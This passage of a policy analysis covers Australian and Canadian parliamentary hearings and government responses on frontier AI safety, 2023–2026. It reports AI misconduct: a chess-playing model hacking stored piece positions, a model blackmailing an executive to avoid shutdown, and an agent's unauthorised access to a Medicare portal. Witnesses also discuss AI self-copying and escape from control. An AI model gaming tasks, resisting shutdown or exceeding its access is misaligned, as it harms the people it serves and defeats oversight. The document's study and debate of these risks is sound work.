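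Hunter Jay's main concern was catastrophe, as it had been in his 2024 letter to the senators. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, he complained that the government had ignored the two most important kinds of risk, misuse of highly capable models and loss of control. He is right about loss of control. He slightly overstates his case on misuse, since the government did mention the synthetic biology working group, though that one line is hardly a policy. Jay thought AI systems might become able to evade human control in two to five years. Counted from April 2026, that range ends in 2031, the same year he had given the senators. He also thought the institute's budget was too small and wanted it to do technical research as well as evaluations.

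Three months later Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, gave a much fuller account of the government's thinking in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney. He divided AI safety into two "horizons". The nearer one covers familiar problems such as unsafe products and unfair automated decisions. The farther one includes AI that spreads dangerous biological knowledge and, "above all, misalignment", by which he meant systems that pursue goals other than the ones people intended. He described an experiment in which researchers asked leading models to beat a strong chess engine, and one that was losing hacked the files that stored the positions of the pieces. In another test, a model acting as a company's email agent found out that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model used blackmail in 96% of trials. Charlton added that researchers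 had set up this situation deliberately.

He defended relying on existing law by arguing that regulators of medicines, workplaces and consumer products already understand their sectors and can apply "faster rules", with new powers where they need them. He also said that safety and innovation were not in conflict, because people will not use technology they distrust. Sadler had made a similar argument to senators in 2024. The institute had started testing frontier models in its first month, signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts in May, and begun a project on AI alignment with CSIRO, the national science agency.

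The argument about speed is convincing for near-term risks but weaker for misalignment, which arises while a company is training a model, before a medicines or workplace regulator has anything to inspect. Charlton himself said that Australia does not let aircraft fly without certifying them as airworthy and should not let unaligned AI into critical infrastructure. Certification requires an authority that can refuse it, but the government had not given the institute that power.

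### The breach and the new standards

Charlton told his audience that testers were finding these behaviours "before they can be discovered in the wild". About four weeks earlier, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent had gained access without permission to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public government portal with data on Australia's national health insurance scheme. Charlton did not know about the incident, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The agent reached non-public files but no personal details, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

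The government had begun to change course before it learned of the breach. On 15 July, the same week as Charlton's speech, the prime minister promised a set of "Australian Standards for AI" and legislation by early 2027, and announced an Office of AI in his own department. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, said the standards would build on the government's existing expectations for data centres. SBS, a public broadcaster, called this a shift away from light-touch regulation after months of pressure from the technology industry and from people worried about AI's effect on the economy. It said the standards would cover education and training, workplace rights and productivity, and would make data centres pay for the extra water they used. Albanese did not say who would have to comply. The July plan included little on catastrophic risk.

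After OpenAI's disclosure, the government commissioned a review in September and published it on 10 November. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, said that advanced systems would probably continue to behave in ways that are "difficult to predict, monitor and control". It found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious hackers and was unprepared for an incident of this kind. It also found that OpenAI's first disclosure was too slow. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, which included considering a duty on AI companies to report misaligned behaviour within a set time.

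On the same day, Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI. Companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). They would also have to identify and manage serious risks, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The plan covers fewer models than the Senate committee's Recommendation 3, which applied to every general-purpose model, but it regulates how the leading companies develop their models more closely. As of late November, the government had not settled the penalties or drafted the law.

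### The Joint Select Committee of 2026

Both houses set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026, before the breach became public. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) lists its terms of reference as national security, productivity, competitiveness, living standards, data sovereignty, copyright and the adequacy of existing laws. The Coalition, which had proposed the committee, gave a similar list when Hastie and colleagues announced it. Neither summary mentions catastrophic risk, loss of control or the testing of frontier models. As in 2024, witnesses who wanted to discuss these topics had to raise them under a broader heading, most likely national security.

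They also had little time. Submissions closed on 14 September and the final report was due on 30 November. *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), a petition on GetUp's activist website, objected to the deadline and to the dominance of the two major parties. Kate Chaney was the only independent member, so Pocock, who had taken the most interest in frontier safety in 2024, had no seat.

The committee took up the breach, a subject not named in its terms of reference. In early October it questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who apologised and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. Walsh then wrote in *The Guardian* that the committee should have asked Kwon harder questions. When Walsh appeared as a witness on 21 October, the deputy chair, Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied any himself, as Brookes (2026) reported in *Toby Walsh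 bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*.

By then the committee had sent its first advice to the prime minister. In a letter of 12 October, it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Both measures were more intrusive than anything the 2024 committee had recommended.

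The final report came out by 24 November with more than 40 recommendations. They include a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and the safety regulator that Albanese had announced two weeks earlier, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Much of the rest concerns copyright, workplaces and small businesses.

### How much the 2024 testimony contributed

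| Request or recommendation in 2024 | Government response, April 2026 | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A national AI safety institute | Funded, without regulatory powers | Operating, and due to work with the planned regulator |
| Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA | Not mentioned | Not among the duties announced in November |
| Mandatory testing of general-purpose models | No direct answer | Independent evaluation promised, for frontier companies only |
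| One AI act for the whole economy | Existing law preferred | Ruled out; a narrower law promised |

Of the government's actions, the institute is the one for which the witnesses can most plausibly claim credit. Its tasks closely match what Good Ancestors had requested, and nobody had campaigned for it longer. But the government had already committed to an institute in the Seoul Declaration three months before Sadler and Pour testified, other countries had working institutes to copy, and the Senate committee had not recommended one. The campaigners probably made it harder for ministers to forget their promise, but it would be difficult to show that they did more, and they did not get a budget as large as the British institute's. The institute is also part of the industry department, which is responsible for promoting AI, so it only partly avoids the conflict of purposes that Sadler had warned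 about.

The frontier standards came about much more because of the breach. The government had heard the case for mandatory testing in 2024, shelved its guardrails in 2025, and promised duties specifically for frontier companies only after an AI agent had entered one of its websites. Still, Charlton's speech shows that at least one minister had accepted much of the witnesses' reasoning about misalignment before anyone in the government knew of the breach. This may help explain why the government's reply addressed how companies develop their models as well as website security.

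The act the committee wanted probably would not have prevented the breach. The guardrails centred on testing systems before and after release, but the agent seems to have acted during OpenAI's own development work. Kwon's testimony suggests this, because he told the joint committee that staff could now stop training if a model used the internet improperly. The November standards would cover development too, but Australia would have to enforce them against companies that do most of that work in another country.

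## Canada's industry committee and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, 2023 to 2025

The industry committee of Canada's House of Commons already had an AI bill to amend when safety witnesses appeared before it. The government had introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The bill combined three proposed acts: a new privacy law for companies, a tribunal to hear privacy cases, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, known as AIDA. The House sent the bill to the committee in April 2023. The Liberals governed without a majority, so they needed votes from at least one other party to pass it.

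### The bill and its late amendments

AIDA set duties for companies that developed or operated "high-impact" systems, but left the government to define that term later by regulation. It covered only harm to individuals, which it defined as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss. A senior official chosen by the minister would enforce the act as commissioner, with only the powers the minister delegated.

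Such a law suits a hiring tool, whose purpose the regulator knows in advance, but a model like the one behind ChatGPT has no single use. François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, therefore proposed amendments in autumn 2023 and sent the committee a letter about them on 28 November. They would write seven classes of high-impact use into the act, including hiring, health care and online content moderation, and let the government change the list by regulation. They would also create a separate category for general-purpose systems. Before releasing one, a developer would have to assess its possible adverse effects and test whether its safeguards worked.

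The committee was already hearing witnesses by then. On 5 December Bernard Généreux, a Conservative member, complained that he had not yet had a chance to read the amendments. Jean-François Gagné, the founder of Element AI, had read them on the train to the hearing, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 101* (2023).

### Bengio's evidence

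Yoshua Bengio testified by video to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 5 February 2024. He said that he and other leading researchers had shortened their estimates of when AI would reach "human levels of broad cognitive competence", his definition of AGI. He now believed that superhuman AI could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years, but he warned that the timing was very uncertain (official transcript, *Evidence Number 108*, 2024).

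Bengio gave no probabilities. He argued from the early end of his range of timelines that superhuman AI might be only a few years away and governments were not ready, so they had to prepare now. That is a reasonable case for precaution, but a committee member could accept it and still think the danger was probably fifteen years off.

He wanted the act to list threats to national security and society among its high-impact categories. He gave three examples of dangerous capabilities: a system might be easy to adapt for designing cyberattacks and weapons, it might deceive and manipulate people at least as well as a human could, or it might find ways to copy itself against its programmers' instructions.

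Bengio's main proposal was a registry in which the developer of any system above a certain size would have to tell the government about its safety tests and security measures, starting before the system was fully trained. The regulator would use this information to set the conditions for future permits, and companies would bear the cost of showing that their systems were safe. He suggested a starting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, copied from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. (The transcript has "operations per second", but the American figure is a total for the whole of training.) Probably no model had reached that threshold by February 2024, so the registry would have had very few entries at first.

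He wanted these rules to apply as soon as the act passed, because the government would otherwise need about two years to write regulations before it could enforce anything. He argued that an imperfect law that regulators could adapt later was better than no law or a long delay.

Rick Perkins, a Conservative, disagreed. In his experience, Parliament took five to ten years to revisit a law. He also did not want to give the department a "blank cheque" to make AI policy without coming back to Parliament. This objection was serious because Bengio's plan depended on that kind of delegated power. Bengio replied later in the hearing that the technology and its misuse would change too quickly for detailed legislation, and that a law based on principles was the only workable protection. The hearing did not settle whether outdated rules or unaccountable officials were the greater danger.

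Perkins also asked whether the category for general-purpose systems was too broad. A company in his constituency was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams, and he doubted that this needed federal oversight. Bengio thought the category was essential because general-purpose systems could be the most dangerous if misused and their harms were the least certain. He said stricter rules for them would also encourage companies to build specialised systems, which are safer and are what most businesses need.

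Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, asked what Canadians risked without a law. Bengio named disinformation first, then cyberattacks, which he said might come a year or two later, and then AI help for people who wanted to build weapons. He did not mention loss of control in this answer, and no member asked how a system might come to copy itself or resist correction.

Généreux doubted that the Act would stop terrorists or scammers. Bengio answered that it would make Canadian companies protect their systems from theft, but that criminals could still use systems from other countries, so Canada also needed treaties. Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois compared the registry to the approval of medicines. Bengio agreed and added bridges, trains and meat processing as examples.

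Brad Vis, another Conservative, said that he had a one-year-old daughter and kept hearing about "20-year threats". He wondered whether lawmakers were fooling themselves by thinking they could stop what was coming. Bengio admitted that nothing known at the time could guarantee safety, but thought it would be foolish not to try. Vis had taken the far end of Bengio's range as the forecast, which was an easy mistake because Bengio had not told members which part of the range he thought most likely.

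### How soon, according to whom

Two other witnesses gave shorter timelines. Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the safety company Gladstone AI, had testified on 5 December. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, appeared on 29 January alongside Todd Bailey, general counsel of Scale AI. Bailey's organisation is a Canadian body that supports industrial AI projects and is unrelated to the American company of the same name.

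| Witness | What would arrive | When | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Superhuman AI | Within two decades, possibly a few years | His own view and that of many colleagues |
| L'Allié | Human-level AI | Two to five years, with a 5–10% chance in 2024 | "Many leading experts" for the range; engineers at leading companies for 2024 |
| Harris | Human-level AI | Two to five years | Researchers at leading companies |
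| Harris | Danger on the scale of weapons of mass destruction | Possibly by 2026 | Researchers at leading companies |
| Bailey | A "world-ending risk" | 20 to 30 years | A consensus among experts he had spoken to |

Harris and L'Allié relied on people at the same few companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Those people know the technology best, but they also work where rapid progress is commonly expected. Bailey did not name his experts either. L'Allié's range runs to January 2029 and gave human-level AI at most a one-in-ten chance of arriving in 2024, so its absence that year does not refute the estimate. Harris's forecast for 2026 has held up fairly well as a claim about risk, given the weapons safeguards that developers added in 2025, although no attack on that scale has followed.

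L'Allié made two arguments, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*. First, he said that if a human can design a weapon of mass destruction, an AI system smarter than humans can too, and the wrong people might use it. Second, he said that such a system could by definition outcompete people, who would be unable to stop it if accident or poor design led it to treat them as a threat. He added that research at the leading companies suggested that AI above a certain level of intelligence might behave adversarially by default, and he cited the 2023 statement on extinction.

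The first part is convincing about what such a system could do if anyone builds it. The second needs more support, because being smarter does not by itself give a system access to money, machines or weapons, and L'Allié did not explain how it would get them. He had only five minutes, but the members did not ask him to explain this.

Bailey had opened the same hearing by quoting Franklin Roosevelt on fear. He told members that AI was "still just math that makes predictions based on data" and that they should respect their fears but not legislate based on them. L'Allié seems to have improvised a reply. When he described AI as a very positive force, he added that "we can't let fear take us over", words missing from the text that his organisation, AIGS Canada, published as *"Canada's on us" L'Allié delivers moving oral testimony on Bill C-27*.

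Perkins asked the two men how to reconcile their evidence. Bailey said there was time to regulate. L'Allié compared AI to COVID-19, which seemed to be nothing for a long time and then suddenly was something, because exponential growth is hard to notice early. Neither opposed legislation. L'Allié wanted the schedule to list dangerous capabilities as well as uses, and the act to cover research, openly released models, the government and the military. He wanted to include research because someone could steal or misuse an advanced system before its developer offered it to customers.

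Harris had wanted a stronger act that would forbid developers to train models above a set level of computing power until they could prove that the models lacked certain dangerous capabilities. He also wanted a ban on releasing dangerous models for anyone to download, arguing that if publishing instructions for a bioweapon is illegal, publishing a model that writes them should be too. Gagné objected that computing power was a poor basis for the restriction, because a company could use more of it when a model was answering questions and get the performance of a model ten times larger. Harris accepted that the measure was imperfect but said he knew of none better, and proposed that regulators rather than Parliament set the limit.

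### Harm to individuals and harm to systems

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at the University of Toronto, testified alongside L'Allié and Bailey. She thought AIDA worked too much like product safety law, which focuses on whether a given product might injure its user. Her main example of a risk this approach misses was in financial trading. She said companies would soon release AI agents that buy, sell and run businesses on their own. Each agent might pass a safety assessment, yet large numbers acting at once could destabilise a market. Hadfield also mentioned interference in elections and threats to national security, and called the risk from large models "potentially catastrophic".

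She thought Champagne's amendments did not solve this problem because they still sorted systems by field. All health care software would count as high-impact, whether it booked appointments or diagnosed cancer, while a seriously dangerous system in an unlisted field might not. She wanted the definition to cover any AI likely to cause systemic harm.

Hadfield asked for a mandatory registry of large models, as Bengio did a week later. Companies would disclose what they had built, how large it was, what it could do and what data they had trained it on. When Garon asked whether businesses would see this as a threat, Hadfield answered that only governments would have access to the information. The registry was probably the most practical request the committee heard about frontier AI, because it would have affected few companies and the government would have known which models existed before anyone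 had to decide what to do about them.

Hadfield also proposed that the government license private firms to check AI systems, since regulators could not keep up on their own. Bailey warned that certification could shut out start-ups that, unlike a company such as OpenAI, might not be able to afford it. He suggested that large technology companies were encouraging fear of AI for this reason. A registry with a high size threshold largely avoids this problem, but Bailey also disliked thresholds because he expected companies to stay just below them.

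People with quite different concerns shared Hadfield's criticism of the definition of harm. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University who testified with Bengio, was concerned about discrimination and threats to democracy. He pointed out that rejected job applicants can rarely prove that a biased system was the reason they were rejected, although the bias may be obvious across thousands of applicants. He wanted the act to recognise harm to groups, as the EU's AI Act does. One amendment could therefore have satisfied both the witnesses worried about discrimination and those worried about catastrophe.

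Two days after Hadfield testified, the Liberal member Viviane Lapointe asked Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, about Hadfield's trading example, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Papernot said he was no expert on financial markets, but warned that people struggle to understand how AI systems reach their predictions. Andrew Clement, a retired professor of information studies at the same university, thought organisations should have to take precautions before they "start experimenting on us".

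### Witnesses who wanted a different bill

Clement and the journalist Erica Ifill both objected to how the government had written AIDA and wanted to separate it from the privacy measures. Ifill told members that the government had held no public consultation and published no record of its AI advisory council's discussions. She thought this explained why the bill neglected racism and sexism in AI systems, such as facial recognition that performs worst on Black women. Généreux reminded a later hearing that Champagne had spoken of consulting 300 organisations. Ifill and Champagne may both be right if the department held most of those meetings after introducing the bill.

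Ifill also complained that the commissioner would depend on the minister. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal who supported the bill, agreed. She feared a conflict of interest in a department that both funded the AI industry and policed it. Bengio also thought that no single ministry should control the regulator. Hadfield was less sure, because she worried that an independent body whose only task was preventing harm would give too little weight to the economic benefits of AI, whereas a ministry had to balance the two. Greg Sadler made the same argument as Régis to Australian senators later that year.

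The business witnesses worried mainly about vague rules. Gagné warned that companies would train their models in the United States if they could not tell what compliance in Canada would cost. Foreign developers might also decide not to offer their products in Canada because the market is small. Bailey complained that AI businesses made up only 5% of the committee's witnesses. He wanted Canada to wait until the American and European rules were clearer. Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, replied that the amendments had already made the bill much more specific, and that Canadian companies needed to prepare for the checks that other countries would demand.

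On 5 December, Ed Fast, a Conservative, asked several witnesses whether the committee should go ahead with the amended act. Harris called it "significantly better than nothing". Jennifer Quaid, also of the University of Ottawa, said yes for herself and Castets-Renard. Gagné said no and advised members to keep working on it. The witnesses most worried about catastrophe were among the most willing to accept a flawed bill, because they believed there would be little time to write a better one.

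### Why the bill died

The committee began going through the bill clause by clause in the spring of 2024. By meeting 116, the witnesses were officials from the industry department, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #116 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Members were still working on the privacy half when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. Prorogation ends a session and kills any government bill that has not passed, so the committee never voted on the general-purpose amendments.

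The privacy half of the bill therefore explains much of what happened. It came first, and members had to deal with hard questions, such as whether a company's guess about someone's sexuality counts as that person's information. But AIDA also slowed the privacy law down. In December 2023 Sébastien Lemire of the Bloc Québécois agreed with Gagné that Parliament should pass the privacy measures fairly quickly, but wondered whether to rewrite the AI part altogether. A separate AI bill would not have had to wait behind the privacy measures, but it would still have needed hearings and a majority.

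The committee also lost time to disputes over process. On 11 January 2024 it debated for two hours whether to summon telephone executives over rising prices, without reaching a decision. The same meeting resumed on 29 January to hear L'Allié and Hadfield, and Ryan Williams, a Conservative, used his turn to propose a motion about phone bills, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2024). A week later, after applauding Bengio and his fellow witnesses and letting them go, members argued about phone bills for the last twenty minutes. Jim Balsillie, a prominent critic of the bill, shared a later meeting with executives from the telecoms company Quebecor. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #111 for Industry, Science and Technology* lists "prices" as the "winning word" of that meeting.

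These interruptions took up only hours, so they cannot alone explain the failure. A dispute about Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a federal fund for clean technology, did more damage. The committee had turned to the fund straight after hearing Harris and the other AI witnesses in December 2023. In the autumn of 2024 the opposition accused the government of withholding documents about it, and the resulting debate blocked most business in the House until prorogation. Even if the committee had finished Bill C-27 that autumn, the House would probably not have voted on it.

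There is less evidence that doubt about the risks caused the act to fail. Généreux told Harris that listening to him was like being in a film in which a third world war was about to begin. The testimony reminded Turnbull of a horror film or a science fiction novel. But Turnbull then asked how the law could deal with a danger that nobody could foresee, and Harris described reporting requirements in detail. Even Bailey, the witness most sceptical about catastrophe, rejected self-regulation. Doubt may have made the act seem less urgent than phone bills, but disbelief in the warnings never led members to vote against AIDA.

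### What survived

The government launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023 to cover the period until AIDA took effect, but the code outlasted the bill. Companies that sign it promise to assess foreseeable risks, including malicious use, and to test their systems for weaknesses. Witnesses generally thought it a useful first step that could not replace a law. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party had already seen a voluntary agreement fall short. He had worked for a law that would give independent garages access to carmakers' repair information, but Parliament settled for an agreement that Tesla refused to sign until recently.

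The federal budget of April 2024 included C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened that November. The institute supports research into the risks of advanced AI and works with similar bodies abroad, but it cannot compel a company to submit a model for testing. The same budget provided C$2 billion for computing power. Elissa Strome, who ran Canada's national AI strategy at the research organisation CIFAR, had called for such an investment when she testified to the committee with Bengio. The budget also included C$5.1 million for the office of the AI commissioner, a role that was lost when the bill failed.

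On the uptake scale, the witnesses' claims about weapons and loss of control reached only "heard", as did the registry. The committee never issued a report on the bill. Minister Champagne's proposed amendments would have put duties on the developers of general-purpose systems but were never adopted.

The government funded safety research without going through the intermediate steps. L'Allié had asked for public investment in it less than three months before the budget, but Canada had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Britain and the United States had already set up AI safety institutes. Bengio may have had more influence outside the committee room because, as he told members in his opening statement, he co-chaired the government's advisory council on AI. He testified in Ottawa again after the bill died.

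## Canada's committee hearings on AI from 2025

Bill C-27 died in January 2025, and Canadians elected a new Parliament that April. Its committees had no AI bill to amend, so they returned to the subject through inquiries. Witnesses could now discuss extinction without relating it to a clause in a bill, but members could do little with their advice except include it in a report.

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics agreed on 17 September 2025 to assess AI, "the challenges it poses, and how it should be regulated" (*Evidence*, 2025). It was still hearing witnesses and had not yet reached conclusions when Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, appeared on 5 February 2026 (*Evidence*, 2026). The House industry committee, which had handled Bill C-27, heard Yoshua Bengio again at its 29th meeting of the new Parliament, some time after California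 passed a law on frontier AI in September 2025. It is unclear whether either committee has since reported.

On 2 October 2025 the Senate authorised its social affairs committee to study data governance and sovereignty, "ethics, privacy and safety", and the risks, benefits and social impact of AI. The committee held six meetings between February and May 2026, heard 29 witnesses and published an interim report in June. Its final report is due by 31 December 2026.

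### Leahy and Alfour's case for a ban

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run the AI safety research company Conjecture, testified to the ethics committee on 1 December 2025. Leahy also advises ControlAI, a non-profit that Alfour helped to found and that lobbies lawmakers in several countries about the risk of extinction. According to the committee's *Evidence* (2025) for that day, both witnesses talked about superintelligence rather than AGI. By superintelligence, Leahy meant AI that outperforms everyone at every mental task that matters and can act without people being able to supervise or control it.

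Leahy began by saying that AI companies don't understand how their models work, because they train them instead of programming them line by line. He quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that developers understood perhaps 3% of how they work. Leahy thought that figure was too high. Companies are also using AI to do AI research, and Leahy said that once a system can build better systems, it may already be too late to intervene. He found it hard to imagine a good future for people who did not control a system that could beat them at science, business, politics and war.

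Superintelligence, as Leahy defined it, can act beyond human control, which makes it dangerous almost by definition. The open questions are whether a system that surpasses people at every task would also escape their control, and how close companies are to building one. The witnesses' main argument on the first question was that developers do not understand their own systems. On the second, Leahy said that "leading scientists" expected superintelligence by 2030 or sooner, but he did not name them or give a probability. Later in the hearing, one of the two witnesses mentioned expert warnings about systems due in three to ten years, or as late as 2035. No member asked them to reconcile the two estimates.

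Leahy wanted Canada to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk, begin negotiating an international ban, and prevent anyone from developing it in Canada. The treaty would also restrict "precursors", things that bring superintelligence closer. Alfour said that some precursors, such as data centres and hacking tools, are valuable in themselves, so no country will want to give them up alone. Others, such as systems that do AI research without human supervision, have narrower uses. The chair stopped him for time as he began to say what Canada could do at home, but a later answer included some measures: governments could stop research programmes aimed at superintelligence, limit the release of model weights and require a kill switch in every data centre.

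Leahy used the 1987 Montreal Protocol as a model, in which Cold War rivals agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It is a fair example of enemies cooperating against a shared danger, but they agreed to it after scientists had found the hole in the ozone layer. Leahy was asking governments to act before anyone had observed the damage.

Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped development and other countries did not. Alfour, who had 20 seconds to reply, said that stopping would not hurt Canada because no country could control a superintelligence. Michael Barrett, also a Conservative, asked whether Canada would be left watching an arms race, without the tools to defend itself, if Russia or China stayed out of the treaty. The witnesses answered that once somebody builds a superintelligence, everyone loses, no matter who built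 it. Until then, they said, the race is real and countries gain a lot from stronger systems, which is why they need an international agreement.

This did not answer Barrett's question about defence, and it weakens Alfour's claim that every country would benefit from stopping on its own. The witnesses also thought that developers would probably not recognise the first superintelligence until it was too late. If they are right, a government that gains from each stronger system cannot tell which will be the last safe one, so self-interest will not reliably make it stop in time. The plan therefore depends on the cooperation that Barrett doubted.

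Other safety witnesses asked for less. A week earlier, the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, had told the committee that a global shutdown was not yet politically feasible and proposed building the technical, legal and institutional means to carry one out later. When Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois asked about this "off-switch", one of the Conjecture witnesses saw value in it but warned against waiting for a superintelligence to appear. He recalled asking an employee of a large technology company whether it could shut down all its servers. The employee said no, because nobody there knew where they all were. The story supports the Institute's proposal better than it supports an immediate ban, since a government would struggle to enforce a halt on servers that their owner cannot find.

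### Bengio's more modest request

In February 2024 Bengio had wanted a registry of large models and, eventually, permits to develop them. This time he asked the industry committee for less. When Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc asked what kind of law Canada needed, he said companies should have to be open about how they manage risks, and the process should show that their systems will not cause harms that scientists can anticipate. "That is all," he added. He said California, New York and the European Union had already followed this template (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #29 for Industry and Technology*).

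Bengio's account of the danger centred on autonomy. An autonomous system works with little or no human oversight, which causes many problems if it is also unreliable, but companies want autonomy because they need it to automate more jobs. Bengio said studies increasingly found chatbots behaving as if they had goals and self-interest. He attributed this to how developers train them, although nobody really knows what is going on inside them. He said companies and countries were still racing to build AI "smarter than all of us" because they believed it would give superpowers to whoever controlled it, if anyone could.

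Bengio did not think this was inevitable. Kelly DeRidder, a Conservative from Kitchener, asked how such systems differed from the specialised AI that helps people with brain injuries in her city. Bengio replied that most AI in medical research is a different technology from chatbots, and that the government could invest in AI that people use as a tool. DeRidder concluded that specialised AI was an economic opportunity and that superintelligent AI called for caution, and Bengio agreed. Another Conservative had drawn the same distinction in 2024, out of fear that a law on general-purpose systems would also apply to a company using AI to sort scallops from clams.

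Ste-Marie mentioned the common view that companies develop more AI in the United States because European rules are strict. Bengio called this a myth and blamed investors' aversion to risk and lack of confidence. He said that all but one of the American companies had accepted the European requirements, and that the EU's code of practice "simply asks companies to do what they were already doing". A law that requires what companies already do is easier to pass, but it can achieve less. It would mainly prevent companies from dropping their safety practices when competition got tougher, and allow a regulator to step in if something went wrong.

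Dominique O'Rourke, a Liberal, noted that witnesses were predicting AI would displace workers within two to five years, but also wanted careful legislation and agreements between countries, some of which rejected any rules at all. O'Rourke asked Bengio how Canada could do all of this in time. Bengio recommended starting with a few democracies that shared Canada's concerns. On the pace, he said, "I think we need to go faster. I don't know how to do that." He pointed to the response to the pandemic and the support for Ukraine as proof that governments can act quickly when they take a problem seriously. Both of those emergencies were obvious, however, which makes them imperfect precedents for a danger that many people still doubt.

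A small group of democracies would also have trouble influencing companies in the United States and China. Bengio acknowledged to the Senate committee on 12 March 2026 that American companies might respond to a strong Canadian law by withholding their products. He said Canada was too small to influence their decisions.

### Hinton before the Senate

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, appeared before the Senate committee on 26 February 2026. He spent eight of his ten minutes explaining how a chatbot understands a sentence, because his argument for concern depends on that explanation (Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026).

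Hinton told senators that language models convert each word into thousands of features, so that "cat" becomes a combination of things like having whiskers and being a pet, and then use the features of all the words so far to predict the next one. Many early AI researchers thought instead that understanding meant translating a sentence into symbols and applying logical rules to them. Hinton compared words to LEGO blocks that can change shape a little, with hands that have to fit into gloves on the other blocks. Understanding a sentence means adjusting the blocks until everything fits. In his view brains and chatbots both do this, so chatbots really understand what they are saying. He said that people are therefore creating "alien beings", and that most experts expect them to become more intelligent than us within 20 years.

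Hinton gave no probability and did not define "more intelligent" further. His explanation supports the claim that these systems could become very capable, but does not show why they would want to take control. He called for urgent research on how to prevent them from wanting it, but did not make the usual argument for why they would, which is that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal.

Hinton also gave senators reasons to treat forecasts with caution. He said nobody can see ten years ahead, because ten years earlier not even enthusiasts like him had predicted today's language models. When Sharon Burey, a senator and physician, brought up his 2016 prediction that radiologists would lose their jobs, he admitted that it had not come true. AI now helps to read scans, but doctors order many more of them. Given this uncertainty, superhuman AI could arrive later than the 20 years he mentioned,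 or much sooner.

Unlike Leahy, Hinton did not believe in slowing AI down, because it has so many good uses in health care, education and industry. He wanted the government to pay for research into living safely with more intelligent systems. He thought perhaps 1% of AI researchers were working on this. He suggested giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. If nobody solves the problem in time, he told the committee, "I think we're toast." In the nearer term, he wanted companies to test chatbots thoroughly before releasing them and to report the results.

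Senator Katherine Hay asked how a government could legislate for maternal instincts. Hinton said nobody knew whether it was even possible to create them. She later asked whether Canada could keep out chatbots that had not met its rules, and he said he had no idea. This second question was harder for his practical proposal, which was to require testing. He had suggested earlier that if Europe, Canada and South Korea all insisted on testing, American companies might go along because they want to sell the same product everywhere. That is plausible for a large enough group of countries, but much less so for Canada alone.

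Chantal Petitclerc, another senator, asked what the tests would look for. Hinton said they could check, for example, whether a chatbot encourages children to kill themselves and how easily a user can trick it into explaining how to make a bomb. Such tests would catch some serious harms but would not reveal whether a system was working against its operators. David Duvenaud, who testified straight after Hinton, had led a team at Anthropic that tested for this.

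Hinton was more hopeful than Barrett about international cooperation. He expected governments only to pretend to cooperate on cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, where their interests conflict. But he argued that no government wants AI to take over, so any country that found out how to prevent it would gladly tell the others. This is a good argument for sharing safety research. It gives less support to Leahy's treaty, because giving up a profitable race is a much greater sacrifice than telling a rival about a discovery.

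### Jobs, rights and adoption

Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thought that AI could do lasting damage to society even if it always followed instructions. He expected it to compete with people in almost every important economic role within about a decade. AI would also fill most of the new jobs it created, so workers would permanently lose their bargaining power. He argued that governments invest in people partly because they need their labour, and would have less reason to look after citizens who had become "troublesome wards of the state". No country could opt out alone, since its competitors would overtake it. His argument is weakest where it links political power to work. Politicians still court pensioners, who do not work, so unemployed voters would not necessarily lose their influence.

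Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, was on the same panel and objected to discussing AI as a future problem. "There is nothing hypothetical to consider here," she told senators. She said language models had already mistranslated in immigration and health care settings and given patients wrong diagnoses, and older risk-scoring systems had wrongly denied people housing and medical benefits. She wanted independent audits before companies release a system, and monitoring afterwards by the organisations that use it.

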